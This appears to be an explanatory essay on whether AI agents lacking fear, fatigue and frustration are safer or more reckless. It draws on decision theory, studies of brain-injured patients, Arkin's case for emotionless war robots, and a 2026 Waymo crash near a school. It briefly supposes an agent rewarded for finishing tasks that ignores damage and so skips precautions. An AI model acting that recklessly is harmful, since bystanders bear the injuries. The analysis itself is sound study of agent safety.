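# Does the absence of fear, fatigue and frustration make AI agents safer or more reckless?

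## What fear, fatigue and frustration do for people, and the argument for agents without them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include a driverless car that takes a passenger across a city, a trading program that works through a large order for shares, and a language model that edits and re-tests software until it runs. People who build such agents, and some who study them, say agents have an advantage over humans in the same job because they do not panic, tire or lose patience.

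Many researchers in psychology and evolutionary biology think fear, fatigue and frustration help people decide how much risk to accept and when to give up. Computer scientists have drawn on that idea since the late 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers on emotion in agents that learn from reward. It traces interest in the subject partly to patients whose brain injuries had impaired their emotions and who then failed at work and in social life.

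An agent's safety depends on what it does when danger is likely or progress has stopped, and therefore on whether something inside it serves the function that fear or frustration serves in a person. Whether any machine feels fear is a separate question that can be left open.

### What the three states do

*Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) defines an emotion as a program that coordinates the mind's other programs in a particular kind of situation, switching some on and others off. Its example is a person alone at night who notices signs of a stalker or a predator. The person hears creaks and rustles that would normally pass unnoticed, feels less hungry, tries to remember where there was a tree to climb, and starts to see a hallway closet as a hiding place. The most important change for safety is that fear lowers the decision threshold, the amount of evidence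 of danger a person needs before acting on it. A frightened person therefore catches more real threats but also has more false alarms.

Fear also seems to affect how people estimate danger. *Self-regulation of emotional responses to Zika* notes that frightened people tend to overestimate how likely bad outcomes are. Fear can therefore raise a person's caution to the right level or past it. Ideally, it would produce risk calibration, which is caution that matches the probability and severity of the harm.

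None of this requires the walker to feel afraid. Cosmides and Tooby treat conscious feeling as a separate question, since people often behave as if they had an emotion while denying that they feel it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reached a similar view from experiments. His *As soon as there was life, there was danger* describes studies in which threatening images, flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, activated the amygdala (a brain region involved in responses to threat) and changed people's physiology, although they reported no fear. According to *Understanding Emotions*, LeDoux has since decided that "fear" should mean only the conscious feeling, and regrets having called the amygdala's circuit a "fear system". The term "functional emotion" avoids this dispute, which is mostly about a word. It means an internal state that changes behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anyone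 feels anything.

The function of fatigue is harder to identify, because researchers disagree about what fatigue is. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes one camp that thinks mental work drains a limited resource, which runs low in a tired person, and another that thinks fatigue reflects a judgement about costs and benefits. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Myers and colleagues, 2013) presents the leading version of the cost-benefit view. In this model, the brain's capacity for controlled thought can serve only a few tasks at once, so using it on one task has an opportunity cost, the value of the next-best use. The feeling of effort is how a person experiences the comparison between the two, and it pushes them to put less effort into the current task.

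In the model described in *Feeling the force*, daydreaming is the standard alternative to working on a task. It is immediately pleasant and always available, and a hard memory task shuts it out more completely than an easy version, which is why the hard version feels like more effort. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, the model holds that fatigue grows over a long session because people expect less benefit from giving a task their full attention as they get used to it. On this view, a clerk flags at four in the afternoon because the work no longer seems worth the attention, not because some resource has run out. The model treats tiredness from lack of sleep separately.

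Philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether opportunity cost explains the feeling of effort. *When do we experience effort?* (Holton and Holton, 2026) makes two objections. First, if effort tracked how a task compares with its alternatives, the feeling should vanish when the benefits are large enough. That happens when a dull book read for a book club gets good, but cycling up a steep hill to a party stays effortful however good the party promises to be. Second, many costs do not feel like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's rebuke, but watching television is still easy. Holton and Holton propose that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as pain, hunger or fatigue. These objections weaken opportunity cost as a complete theory of how effort feels. Fatigue would still serve much the same function, though,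 because Holton and Holton also hold that it prompts people to stop what they are doing.

Frustration has had less attention. The plainest account is again Holton and Holton's. Their example is someone who spends two fruitless hours on a software fault, growing more frustrated as each attempt fails, until the frustration prompts them to slam the laptop shut and quit. Quitting can be useful, because someone who stops repeating a failed fix can look for another one or ring a friend. But frustration can also come out, as they put it, "rather more destructively". A theory that Moerland and colleagues summarise suggests this happens when people judge a situation harmful to their goals, hold someone responsible, and feel they have some power over it. They then become angry, and may attack whoever seems to be in the way instead of trying a new approach.

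Fatigue and frustration are stopping signals, meaning things that lead an agent to give up, pause, ask for help or try another way. Pain is one too; *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* describes both effort and pain as interrupting what a person is doing.

### When a false alarm is worth having

How low should fear set the threshold? The answer follows from a short calculation that works for any agent, frightened or not. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Taking a precaution when there is no danger is a false alarm, and taking none when the danger is real is a miss. Measure the cost of each mistake against what the right response would have cost in the same circumstances. Then the expected loss from each choice is

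- with the precaution: (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm
- without it: *p* × C_miss

The precaution is the better choice when the loss without it is the larger of the two, that is, when *p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If missing a danger is as bad as a false alarm, the agent should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the agent should act when the probability of danger is above 1/1,001, just under 0.1%.

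In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse worked out when an animal should flee. Suppose that panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories of an antelope's energy and an attack by a predator does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The antelope should then run from any noise that has more than a one in a thousand chance of coming from a predator, because an attack is a thousand times as harmful as fleeing. At that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 flights are false alarms.

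The figure of 999 applies only to the faintest noises worth running from. Across all flights, the share of false alarms depends on how well an animal can tell a lion from a mouse. In one of Nesse's fuller calculations, one cue in ten comes from a real danger, and the cues for danger and safety overlap a good deal. The best policy then catches 99.96% of real dangers, and 89% of its alarms are false. Doubling the distance between the two kinds of cue lowers that share to 65%, so most alarms are still false even when the cues are easier to tell apart. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

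He calls this the smoke detector principle, and *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies it to anxiety, cough, vomiting and fever. Manufacturers set smoke alarms to go off over burnt toast because the sensor can respond in the same way to smoke from toast and smoke from a house fire. Johnson and colleagues (2013) use this example to argue that the rule is a general principle of engineering. Frequent needless fear can be a good policy, but a single scare is not enough to judge whether it is.

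The rule favours fear only when the threat is common or harmful enough. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) uses the example of a place with nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a needless jump, a walker should jump even when what he sees is more than five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. If the snakes are rare and nearly harmless, he should ignore even things that look rather like snakes.

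The threshold rule has a more awkward limit when decisions repeat. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up ten units of energy to breed. It uses one unit in each period, gains two if it forages, and dies if it forages near a predator or runs out of energy. Raising the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% made the best policy bolder, because an animal that hides whenever danger is common runs down its reserves and must take worse risks later. The effect disappears if hiding uses no reserves, and it weakens if the danger is likely to pass soon. The threshold rule still works, but only if the harm from a false alarm includes its effect on later choices. An agent with a battery to recharge or a deadline to meet could face the same problem.

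Evolved fear responses can also go wrong in ways that a designer might avoid. Nesse describes how experience changes the threshold for fear. Repeated harmless exposure raises it, and each narrow escape lowers it, which is useful as long as the escapes are real. But people who have a panic attack tend to react as if they had met a predator, which lowers the threshold and makes another attack more likely. Some end up afraid to leave the house.

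### The argument for agents without them

The case for agents without these states is usually made in passing. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fear, fatigue and frustration cause human errors.
2. AI agents do not have these states.
3. Nothing useful disappears along with them.
4. So AI agents decide better than people do.

The best-known version of this argument concerns war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that armed robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Some of his six reasons, such as better sensors and faster handling of information, have nothing to do with emotion. The others are that a robot need not protect itself, that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement or lead to anger and frustration, and that a robot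 need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit people have under stress of bending new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where that habit probably played a part.

His main evidence for the premise that emotions cause errors is a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to admit this as those with low levels. The finding is hard to dismiss, but it is a correlation in self-reported data, and the survey found a similar doubling among those who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem. Those factors may explain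 part of the link between anger and mistreatment.

Arkin's strongest reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself, and the threshold rule explains why this works. If firing is the precaution, a miss means holding fire on a real enemy, and a false alarm means killing a civilian. A soldier may die from a miss, so the soldier fires on thin evidence. Losing a robot is much less serious, so the robot can wait until it is sure. But this argument depends on the stakes and hardly at all on fear. A fearless robot would also shoot early if its designers had put a high value on its survival, and a robot with a functional fear of harming bystanders would hold fire. When the robot is guarding soldiers, a miss can kill them, so much of the advantage is lost.

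The usual reply is that a robot without fear or anger is also without pity. *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), discusses the writer P. W. Singer's worry that, to a robot, firing a missile at a tank is no different from firing it at an eighty-year-old grandmother. The essay expresses doubt that anyone can build an artificial conscience without something like guilt or grief. This objection disputes only the third premise, that nothing useful is lost along with these emotions.

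Arkin's own paper contains evidence for that reply. He warns of "numbed killing" by drone operators in Nevada, whose distance from Afghanistan and Iraq weakens their sense that the dead are human beings. These operators have little to fear for themselves, so if fear were the main problem, they should behave better than other soldiers. Yet Arkin considers their detachment a danger. He can answer that a robot with a reliable rule against shooting civilians can follow it without pity, and that seems right for clear cases. Pity would matter where the rule doesn't cover the situation or the robot misapplies it.

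Arkin also did not want machines with nothing like an emotion. He lists as unsolved the problem of how a robot should adapt its constraints after breaking an ethical norm, which he expects to involve "affective processing", and he has a separate paper called *Moral Emotions for Robots*. His position is narrower than the four-step argument. He would leave out the emotions that do harm in battle and perhaps build in some that restrain it.

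The smoke detector principle is an objection to the first premise, or at least to the way people count errors. An observer who counted needless flights by Nesse's antelope would mark it wrong 89% of the time, even though it was following the best policy available. Similarly, quitting a tedious job can look like weakness but may reflect a fair estimate that the time has better uses.

The second premise, that AI agents have no such states, is safe to assume for a simple trading program but doubtful for language models, which learn from human writing. Researchers have found emotion vectors in these models, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "calm" or "desperate" and can change what the model does. This is enough to count as a functional emotion. If such patterns influence an agent's decisions, it may behave more like a person under pressure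 than the argument assumes.

Most of the problems with the argument concern its third premise. The patients with brain injuries are relevant to it, and so is the fact that emotion is visible. People use a hesitant step or a frightened face to predict what someone is about to do, so an agent that gives no such cues may be harder to share a street with.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because an agent could have none of the listed human failings and still be bad at the task. Arkin acknowledges this when he names software that can tell combatants from civilians as one of the "daunting problems" that remain.

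### No emotion, or no substitute for it

Rejecting the third premise does not require building machines that feel fear. A smoke alarm has no emotions, but it does part of what fear does by warning of danger, and it does this well because somebody chose its threshold with house fires in mind. Similarly, an affect-free agent, one with no internal state that affects its decisions as an emotion would, may still have a fixed threshold for braking, a limit on how often it retries, or an instruction to ask a human when unsure. An affect-free agent with none of these has nothing to replace what fear and frustration do for people.

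In principle, the best substitute for fear is calculation. An agent could apply the threshold rule exactly if it knew the probability of harm and the losses from a needless precaution and from a miss. But Johnson and colleagues point out that decision-makers rarely know the true probabilities precisely, and small errors have serious consequences when the threshold is low. If precaution is worthwhile above a 0.1% chance of disaster, an agent that mistakes a 0.2% chance for a 0.05% chance will go ahead when it should have stopped. The calculation must also include the losses. If designers reward an agent for finishing tasks but don't penalize it for damage along the way, the loss from a miss is in effect zero, and by the rule the agent should never take a precaution that reduces its reward.

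Software does not tire, but it has a counterpart to fatigue in opportunity cost, which exists for any agent whose computing time, budget or human supervisor could be doing something else. A program making its fortieth attempt at a hopeless repair is wasting resources, and it has no basis for stopping unless its designers have given it some running estimate of whether to continue.

A fixed limit would be enough for that program, but it would be less adequate where the danger changes, because it doesn't adjust with experience as human fear does. Some engineers therefore want a substitute that works more like fear. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), by a team at Comenius University in Bratislava, proposes a "fear module" for clinical systems. The module would feel nothing, but it would continuously estimate the risk of a bad outcome, weigh catastrophes heavily, learn from near misses, and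 hand uncertain cases to a doctor. In the paper's example, an assistant for brain surgery estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, which is above its limit, and has low confidence in that estimate, so it refers the decision to the surgeon.

The paper's formula has a sign error. It adds risk to a score and subtracts benefit, then refers a case when the score is low, so a higher risk would make a referral less likely. The formula is easy to correct, but a module built with this error would be worse than no module. The Bratislava team wants a machine that is neither reckless nor paralysed, and asks computer scientists and doctors to test in pilot projects whether this design would produce one.

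## People whose brain injuries blunt fear

Strokes, tumours and infections have left some people with impaired emotions, including fear. Their decisions partly test the premise that losing fear takes away nothing useful. Researchers at the University of Iowa and their collaborators had such patients play two games for money. In a card game, the patients kept choosing options that lost money, while healthy players learned to avoid them. In a coin-tossing game, the patients earned more than healthy players did. All 15 patients who played the coin game had also done badly at the card game, so the difference in results must come from what the two games demand.

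### A card game that the patients lost

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a patient known as E.V.R., who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eye sockets. He got perfect scores on a standard test of flexible reasoning and solved ethical dilemmas on paper about as well as other people. But in his own life he kept making decisions that went badly, and he did not learn from them. No laboratory test could detect what was wrong, so Bechara and colleagues built one, now known as the Iowa gambling task.

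The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a penalty. The player does not know the schedule of penalties, or that the game ends after 100 cards. The card-by-card listing in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives these payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

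| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of about $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, more than the whole loan, while someone who kept to C and D would gain $2,500.

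The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, drew often from A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and a small group of patients with similar injuries started the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with injuries elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had memory problems, played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general does not explain the difference. E.V.R. played three more times over the following months and got no better, while healthy players who repeated the game improved.

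The patients did notice the penalties. After a large loss they avoided the deck, as healthy players did, but they returned to it a few cards later. In a variant where the penalties came at once and the rewards later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues described the problem as "myopia" for the future. They concluded that the patients were neither too fond of rewards nor indifferent to punishment.

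In a follow-up, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa team also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a sign of bodily arousal. Both patients and healthy players reacted after they won or lost. Healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients never did. When the team paused the game at intervals to ask what players knew, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain them by about the 80th. Their skin responses and choices seemed to change before they had even a hunch. Several patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

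The neurologist Antonio Damasio, a member of the team, had already proposed an explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain learns to connect that reaction with that kind of choice. The next time the person considers something similar, the brain brings back the reaction, or a simulation of it, before the person decides. Damasio compares a negative marker to an "alarm bell" and a positive one to a beacon, and he thinks both can work without the person noticing them. On this account, damage to the ventromedial cortex stops the brain from bringing the reaction back, so E.V.R. could describe the consequences of a bad choice perfectly well but lacked the reaction that would have warned against it.

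### What the card game measures

If the hypothesis is right, an agent that only calculates lacks something that calculation does not replace. Critics have disputed most of the evidence for the hypothesis.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players know more than the Iowa team's questions had revealed. The Iowa team had asked broadly what was going on in the game, and people tend to leave out anything they regard as a guess. After the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that, Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate what it paid on average, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one. From the first check onward, most students knew which decks had served them best, and more knew this than acted on it. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and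 their results matched the main findings from Iowa. So the healthy players probably did not need an unconscious bodily signal to tell them what to do.

Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, which left open whether the bodily signal still came first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured it in 32 volunteers. Most knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before then their skin responses did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the early difference in skin responses in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant.

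The skin responses may simply reflect how much is at stake, rather than being warnings. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland describe another team's version, in which the good decks had the larger swings. Players then reacted more strongly before drawing from the good decks, but still preferred them.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal helps people decide, and that critics were wrong to focus on whether people's knowledge of the decks is conscious. They argue that if knowledge produced the anticipatory skin response, it should have appeared in the patients who knew which decks were bad but drew from them anyway. These patients had no such response. Maia and McClelland had suggested that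 the injury could have cut the route from knowledge to both behaviour and the sweat glands. The card game can't distinguish between these explanations, but both sides accept that some patients knew the right choice and did not make it.

The order of the cards is a more serious problem. Deck B pays $100 a card until about the ninth card, so every player first learns that it is a good deck and then has to unlearn this. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, removed this early advantage by reordering the cards within the decks. Maia and McClelland report that patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. Fellows and Farah had already found that such patients learn normally which of two options is rewarded, but have trouble switching when the rule is reversed.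 In a similar experiment by another team, patients could say that the rule had changed but did not change their choices. Both teams found that patients who were worse at switching also had more trouble in daily life.

These results point to a much narrower deficit. "Myopia" is probably the wrong word for it, because each card's penalty arrives with its win, not later. The patients seem to have trouble giving up something that used to work, which means they lack an effective stopping signal. Bechara and colleagues partly agree, arguing that switching itself requires a "stop" signal and that this signal is emotional. They also cite a statistical model in which the latest outcome guides the patients' choices more than the whole record does. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of human studies, likewise describes losses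 as driving the patients away from a deck but losing their influence too soon.

Researchers still disagree about whether that missing influence should be called an emotion. For someone building an agent, the name matters less than its function, which is to keep an old loss affecting choices after a run of wins.

### A coin game that the patients won

In one of Damasio's cases, by contrast, blunted emotion may have helped. A patient with ventromedial damage was driving on an icy road where other drivers hit a patch of ice, braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was wrong, steered gently out of a slide and drove on. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues took this story as a hint that weaker emotions might sometimes improve decisions, and they tested the idea in an experiment published in 2005 as *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*.

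They were thinking of a human weakness that economists call loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Most people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although the bet is worth $25 on average. Someone who refuses it must be weighing each dollar lost more than 1.33 times as heavily as each dollar gained. Loss aversion does the most damage when people judge bets one at a time and never look at the likely total. It may be one reason many people hold bonds when shares have historically paid much more.

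In the experiment each player began with $20 and made 20 decisions. In each round the player could keep $1 or stake it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The expected value of the stake was

½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25

which is 25 cents more than the dollar was worth in the player's pocket. A player who invested every time could expect to finish with $25. Eight wins were enough to get back the original $20, and the probability of having fewer than eight in 20 tosses is only about 13%. Always investing was therefore the best policy for anyone who wanted the highest average return.

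The players were 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, 19 healthy people, and seven patients with damage to other areas. Of the 15, eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), three to the amygdala, and four to regions that register the state of the body.

| | Patients with impaired emotion | Healthy players | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
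| Invested after losing | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after winning | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested in most of the early rounds. The healthy players and the other patients grew more reluctant to invest as the game went on, especially after losing, while the emotionally impaired patients continued as before.

The sums of money overstate the advantage. Each extra investment gained only 25 cents on average, so at these investment rates the three groups should have finished with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The emotionally impaired patients were lucky with the coin and the other patients were unlucky. The better policy accounts for about $1.30 of the $2.90 difference between the emotionally impaired patients and the healthy players. The gap in investment rates is large, and it is stronger evidence than the gap in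 money.

The same deficit can help in one game and hurt in the other because losses are useful evidence only in the card game. Players of the coin game know the odds from the start and watch the experimenter toss the coin, so losing one round doesn't help them predict the next. A player who becomes wary after a loss gives up 25 cents on average for each round missed. In the card game, nobody knows the odds, and losses are almost the only evidence that a deck is bad. A player who fails to become wary, or doesn't stay wary, gives up about $50 on average for every card drawn from A or B instead of C or D.

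Shiv and colleagues draw a related distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and ambiguity, where they don't. They leave open whether the brain handles the two differently. Most of the decisions that make an agent dangerous are more like the card game, because no one gives a driverless car or a software agent the exact odds of an accident.

The coin game is also limited evidence of good judgement, because it contained no bad bets. Someone who accepted every bet would play it perfectly. If tails had paid $1.50, each $1 bet would have returned an average of 75 cents, and a player who kept investing 84% of the time would have lost money on average. The experiment cannot show whether the patients would have noticed the difference. Shiv warned against concluding that emotions are bad overall. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), where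 he taught, people with this kind of brain damage typically lose their jobs and their friends.

### A woman without an amygdala

The patients in both games had injuries that affected emotion broadly, but a woman known as S.M. is a more specific case. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described taking her to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders and to a haunted house, and showing her frightening films. She reported hardly any fear. She had said for years that she hated snakes and avoided them, yet in the shop she held one for several minutes and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. Her actions didn't match what she said, as with the patients who could name the bad decks but still chose from them.

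People have threatened S.M. with a knife and with a gun. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, so her injury may not be the cause of these threats, but Feinstein and colleagues think it makes her slower to recognise danger and get away from it. She can still feel some fear, and in a later experiment she panicked after breathing air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. The amygdala therefore seems to matter more for fear of external threats than for alarm that starts inside the body.

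In a 2010 study, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs offered S.M. and another person with amygdala damage a series of gambles, each with equal chances of winning one sum and losing another. Both were far less loss-averse than comparison players of similar age and background, but they responded normally to changes in a gamble's average value and in how widely its outcomes varied. They compared gains and losses sensibly, gave losses little or no extra weight, and did not accept every bet, which partly answers the worry about the coin game. Because the study tested only two people with amygdala damage and used modest sums, it cannot show how they would treat a loss they could not recover from.

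That extra weight is a mistake in a long series of small, favourable bets, but it can be sensible when one loss would end the series. Under the threshold rule, the right amount of caution depends on how much harm a miss does, and in these gambles a miss never did much harm.

### Fear and anger in healthy people

If losing fear makes people bolder, adding fear should make them more careful. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner tested this in 2001. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), an engineering paper, reports their finding that fear makes people more cautious and averse to risk, while anger gives them a greater sense of control and makes them readier to take risks. Happiness has a similar effect to anger. Fear and anger are both unpleasant but have opposite effects on risk-taking, so an emotion's valence, meaning how positive or negative it is, does not predict its effect on risk-taking.

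Removing a soldier's anger should make the soldier more careful, as Arkin hoped, but removing fear should make the soldier less careful. The net effect of removing both depends on which was stronger in the situation, so knowing that an agent has no emotions isn't enough to predict whether it will be safe or reckless.

Later research mostly supports the idea that fear makes people more cautious. Zhou cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, which found that fear went with fewer risky choices and higher estimates of risk. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models with people, describes the same pattern for fear and anger but adds that results vary by task. It also cites a 2016 experiment in which fear made people more sensitive to losses when a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. This fits the findings on the amygdala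 patients, who had little fear and little loss aversion.

Brain scans of healthy investors support the same conclusion. In a 2005 study that Zhou describes, activity in the anterior insula, which lies deep in a fold of the brain, preceded overly cautious mistakes. In the coin game, the four patients with damage to the insula or to nearby regions that register bodily sensation invested in 91% of rounds, more than the patients with other injuries. Four people are too few to prove much, but their results are consistent with the scans.

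Some of the research Zhou reviews uses a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to commit to an answer. In these experiments, fear made people wait for more evidence. This kind of caution differs from the lowered threshold for danger that Cosmides and Tooby describe. A walker with a low threshold jumps at the first rustle, while someone who needs more evidence for any answer takes longer to decide whether there is a snake, which can be risky when danger is close.

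The effect of fear may also be weaker than the older studies suggest. Zhou notes that a large experiment by Dong and colleagues, published in 2026, found no significant change in people's willingness to take risks after the researchers put them in an emotional state. The emotion in that experiment was incidental, meaning it came from something unrelated to the decision, as when a person watches a sad film and then chooses an investment. A driver's fear of the ice ahead is integral, because it comes from what the driver has to judge. The null result is a good reason to doubt that incidental emotions have much effect on financial choices, but it has little bearing on whether fear of a danger helps people deal with it.

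### From injured brains to designed agents

No patient in these studies is entirely without emotion, and strokes and infections do not affect only fear. Two of the three patients with amygdala damage in the coin game had severe memory loss, although leaving them out did not change the results. Fellows and Farah found that damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in working memory also makes people worse at the card game, and Bechara and colleagues accept this. Some of what looks like missing emotion may therefore be trouble holding information in mind.

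The patients had also lived for many years before their injuries. The driver on the ice did well partly because he remembered what to do, and he had presumably learned it while his emotions were intact. An agent built without fear lacks such experience unless its designers supply it through training data or rules.

An injury also removes one part of a system and leaves the parts that evolved alongside it. The patients still wanted the $100 cards but lacked something to hold that attraction in check, which a designer can provide by other means. A program that kept a running average for each deck would solve most of the card game. After ten cards from deck B, its average would be −$25, and it would move to a deck with a better record. It would need no bodily warning signal, such as sweating, as long as its choices followed its averages. That condition is not trivial, because some of E.V.R.'s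 fellow patients had the right estimates and did not act on them.

The averaging program learns about deck B's $1,250 penalty only when it loses the money, which is harmless because the money isn't real. People can fear snakes, heights or traffic without having been hurt by them first. An agent whose mistakes injure others needs some equivalent of that fear before it makes its first mistake.

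## A robotaxi that hit a child near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl as she ran across a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The crash raised doubts about whether Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had made its cars cautious enough around children.

### What happened on 24th Street

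In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and had nobody in it. At about 8:30, it turned left at a stop sign onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

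Five vehicles were queueing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the approaching Waymo. She moved towards the front of the vehicle, then ran across the street between it and the tall SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight, when she had almost got past it from its left. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee who was remotely assisting the car from Michigan called 911.

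The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists further warning signs in the area: other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" and how Waymo's software is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to the speed limit. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

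### Fast reaction and early caution

Within days, Waymo published its defence in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

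Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this is the wrong comparison. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, would compare the car with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks of the situation. He writes that a child stepping out from between vehicles is a normal event at school dropoff. A careful driver would see the queue and the children and slow down before anyone ran out.

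A short calculation separates the two kinds of safety. The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes take effect, and *a* is how hard it brakes. The first term is the distance it covers before it starts to slow, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Assume hard braking of 7 m/s² for everyone, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds for the car, and one second for a person. The stopping distances are then:

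| | At 17 mph | At 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 5.6 m | 2.3 m |
| Human driver | 11.7 m | 5.9 m |

Waymo is right that fast reactions matter, because at 17 mph its car stops in less than half the distance a human driver needs. But a human driver at 10 mph needs only about 30 centimetres more than the car does at 17 mph, so driving 7 mph slower almost makes up for a reaction time five times as long. At 10 mph, the car would stop in 2.3 metres.

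Another check uses the reported speeds and does not depend on the assumed values. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet further back, and had reacted as fast and braked as hard, it would have stopped before it reached the girl.

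Waymo's own estimate for a human driver also supports Koopman. With the braking assumed above, the Waymo travelled about 5.1 metres between the girl's appearance and the collision. A driver who hit her at 14 mph over the same distance must have started braking after about half a second. If that driver had been going 10 mph before braking, they would have stopped in 3.7 metres, well short of her. A driver going 10 mph who took a full second to react would still have been moving at about 7 mph when they reached her position. But the girl would have had about a quarter of a second longer to get clear, which might have been enough.

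These figures are rough, and Koopman names no particular speed. Plenty of parents probably drive past schools at more than 10 mph. The Waymo was 8 mph below the limit, which may have been a precaution, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of the company's crashes, leaves open whether the car should have been more careful.

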